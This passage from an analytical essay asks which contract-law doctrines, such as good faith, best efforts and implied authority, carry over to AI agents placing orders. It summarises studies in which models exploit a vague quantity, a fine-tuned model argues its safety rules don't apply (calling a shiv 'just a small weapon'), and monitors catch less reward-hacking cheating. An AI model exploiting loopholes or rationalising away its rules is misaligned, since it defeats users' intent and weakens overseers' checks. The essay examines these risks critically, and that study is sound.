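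Mistakes also add up differently when one model places many orders. If 1,000 human buyers each misjudge an order by five boxes, some ordering too many and others too few at random, their errors partly cancel, and the total will typically be off by about 5 × √1,000, or 158 boxes. If one model places all 1,000 orders and always orders five boxes too many, the total will be 5,000 too high.

Extra checks may not catch an error like this. Three checks that each miss 10% of bad orders let through only 0.1% if they fail independently, but up to 10% if they all miss the same ones. Blycha and colleagues therefore recommend spreading checks across different models, mechanisms and organizations.

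A developer can correct a mistaken reading once and update every copy of an agent, whereas Michigan's courts have spent years disagreeing about the same few words. Frequent use also provides the data to find the mistake, if someone looks. A developer could start with a vague standard, then write precise rules for the most common situations.

### Convenient readings of "reasonable"

A capable agent may understand what a user wants and still choose a reading that suits another goal. In *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes*, Choi, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin (2025) tested this with an unstated quantity. They told models to keep as many objects, such as gold rings, as possible, but also to comply with a user who asked for "some" of them. In 318 of 480 trials, Llama 3.1 70B gave away only one object, and it usually gave away only one even when it had 10,000. In a separate test,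 it always recognized that the user wanted more than one.

These models are now old, several others were more generous, and the researchers supplied the conflicting goal. So the experiment shows that some models can exploit a vague quantity, but not that they would without being given a reason.

Training can also provide a reason. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) taught the open model gpt-oss-20b a set of rules, including one against helping people cause serious harm. They then rewarded it for answering harmful requests rewritten as math problems. By the end, it answered such requests about as often as a version that had received only the second training.

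The version that had learned the rules argued that the rules didn't apply in 92% of its harmful answers, compared with 34% for the other version. It argued, for example, that a shiv was "just a small weapon". Reminding the model of its rules didn't restore its refusals to their earlier level. Some of the original training survived, however, and the model lied little more than before.

Companies also look for convenient readings, as Johnson & Johnson did with the factors listed in its contract. The main protection is that someone else decides which reading is right, and an agent's reading needs an outside check for the same reason. A monitor may help by searching the agent's written reasoning for arguments that the rules don't apply. But when Khursheed and colleagues trained models in coding environments that rewarded cheating, monitors caught a smaller share of the cheating by models that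 had learned the rules than by the original model.

### Agreements as the main means of alignment

Some researchers want agreements to do much more than fill gaps. Tan and colleagues propose that the people affected by each kind of AI system negotiate norms for it. They reject aligning AI with the sum of everyone's preferences, because those preferences are hard to compare and no developer has an incentive to serve everyone equally. They argue that people can agree on norms more easily than on a ranking of every possible outcome, and that a system needs fewer resources to follow a limited set of norms than to infer everyone's preferences.

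Both claims seem plausible when applied to how an agent should treat other people, but they help less in working out how much one user wants. People can easily agree that an agent should buy what an office normally uses, but the agent still has to find out what this office uses. Tan and colleagues accept that learning a user's preferences is a separate task. They also want the negotiations to be fair, which is hard while private companies write most of the rules for their own models.

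Blycha and colleagues take the proposal more literally, describing it as using contracts to align AI, although Tan and colleagues had social, legal and moral norms in mind. Their design, the Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA), ties each registered agent to a legally responsible person or company. Software checks the agent's actions against contracts before they go ahead.

An AULA contract can pair a vague promise with an exact one. In one example, an agent must act "as a good agent" and must also call home five times a day to ask how many movie tickets to buy. If nobody answers, it buys none. The software enforces the exact clause immediately, and a court can apply the vague one later. This avoids writing reasonableness into code, but somebody still has to choose the number of tickets. Buying none by default is a version of the zero-quantity rule, which is fine for movie tickets but could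 be dangerous for hospital supplies.

The weakest part of the argument is the claim that contracts can align AI agents because they have long aligned people. People keep their contracts partly because they care about the consequences. AULA's software blocks an action whether or not the agent cares, so it restrains the agent without aligning it. An exact clause also covers only what its drafter thought of. Blycha and colleagues acknowledge that a spending limit and a list of approved customers would both allow a pricing practice that misleads those customers. A person or another model can check a planned action against the vague promise, but then someone has to interpret "good agent". Simulations comparing the harm agents cause with and without AULA are under way, but no results have been reported yet.

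### Whether an optimizer can be bound by a norm

Sarma (2026), in *Agency and Architectural Limits*, argues that language models trained with human feedback cannot treat norms as binding. On this view, a system bound by a norm must refuse some actions whatever the reward, and it needs a mechanism outside its normal processing that stops it when it is about to violate the norm. Training with human feedback instead combines every value into one score. If accuracy is worth 100 points, the system will sacrifice accuracy for 101 points of user satisfaction, and a larger penalty for inaccuracy only increases the amount of satisfaction needed to outweigh it.

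The argument assumes that maximizing a score determines everything the system does. This describes training better than it describes the trained model, which calculates probabilities for the next piece of text and can do so without using a reward. Sarma makes a similar distinction for people, whose minds follow their own logic even though evolution selected for reproductive fitness. If this is why people can respond to norms, it isn't clear why a trained model couldn't. Sarma replies that a refusal learned in training is by definition a weighted part of the reward function, but the refusal's origin in training doesn't settle how it works now.

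Khursheed and colleagues' experiment fits Sarma's prediction that trained boundaries give way when the rewards change. However, it shows that further training can weaken a rule, which does not mean the rule never constrained the model. Sarma also holds that observers can show that the required alarm is absent but can never conclusively show that it is present, so good behavior in a test could not disprove the argument.

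Even if Sarma is right, much of the law on quantity and effort doesn't need absolute limits. Applying the factors in *Orange and Rockland* or the joint-gain measure of best efforts means weighing one consideration against another, which an optimizer can do. Absolute limits, such as a ban on deleting backups, matter more for an agent's authority. Sarma would rely on controls outside the model for these limits, as would Blycha and colleagues.

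Sarma and AULA differ on how much people have to check. Sarma wants independent human judgment of every consequential output, and warns that reviewers under time pressure will check only whether the output looks right. AULA sends people only the cases its contracts can't resolve. For routine paper orders, AULA's approach is more practical, since reading every order would remove much of the benefit of delegating.

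### Which doctrines carry over

Doctrines that help someone make a decision generally carry over better than those that settle a dispute afterwards.

| Doctrine | Does it carry over? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Look for a stated amount, then an estimate or past dealings | Yes | An agent can do this before acting, if records exist |
| Ask why a quantity changed | Yes | The cause is useful evidence before an order as well as after it |
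| Measure best efforts by joint gain | Yes | The measure compares expected costs and benefits |
| Implied authority and the duty to report | Yes | Both depend on what the agent can reasonably know at the time |
| The proportion test | With changes | An unusual amount should prompt a question, and the test should be stricter for irreversible actions |
| Good faith as a test of reasons | With changes | Someone else must judge, because the agent may favor a convenient reading |
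| No stated quantity means no enforceable quantity | With changes | Doing nothing suits irreversible actions but is useless for "collect sources" |
| Damages against whoever breaks the promise | Not for the model | It has no assets, though its developer or user may |
| Mutuality | No | A user can cancel an instruction and owes the agent nothing |
| Freedom to put one's own business first | No | The agent is supposed to work for the user |
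| Leaving vague terms for later cases to settle | No | An agent could repeat a mistake millions of times before a court ruled |

Good faith is the hardest of these to adapt. A court can question a purchasing manager under oath about a strange order and compare the answer with documents and other testimony. A model's explanation may not accurately describe why it acted, but a developer can check it by changing the purchase records, as in the proposed test of the paper agent.
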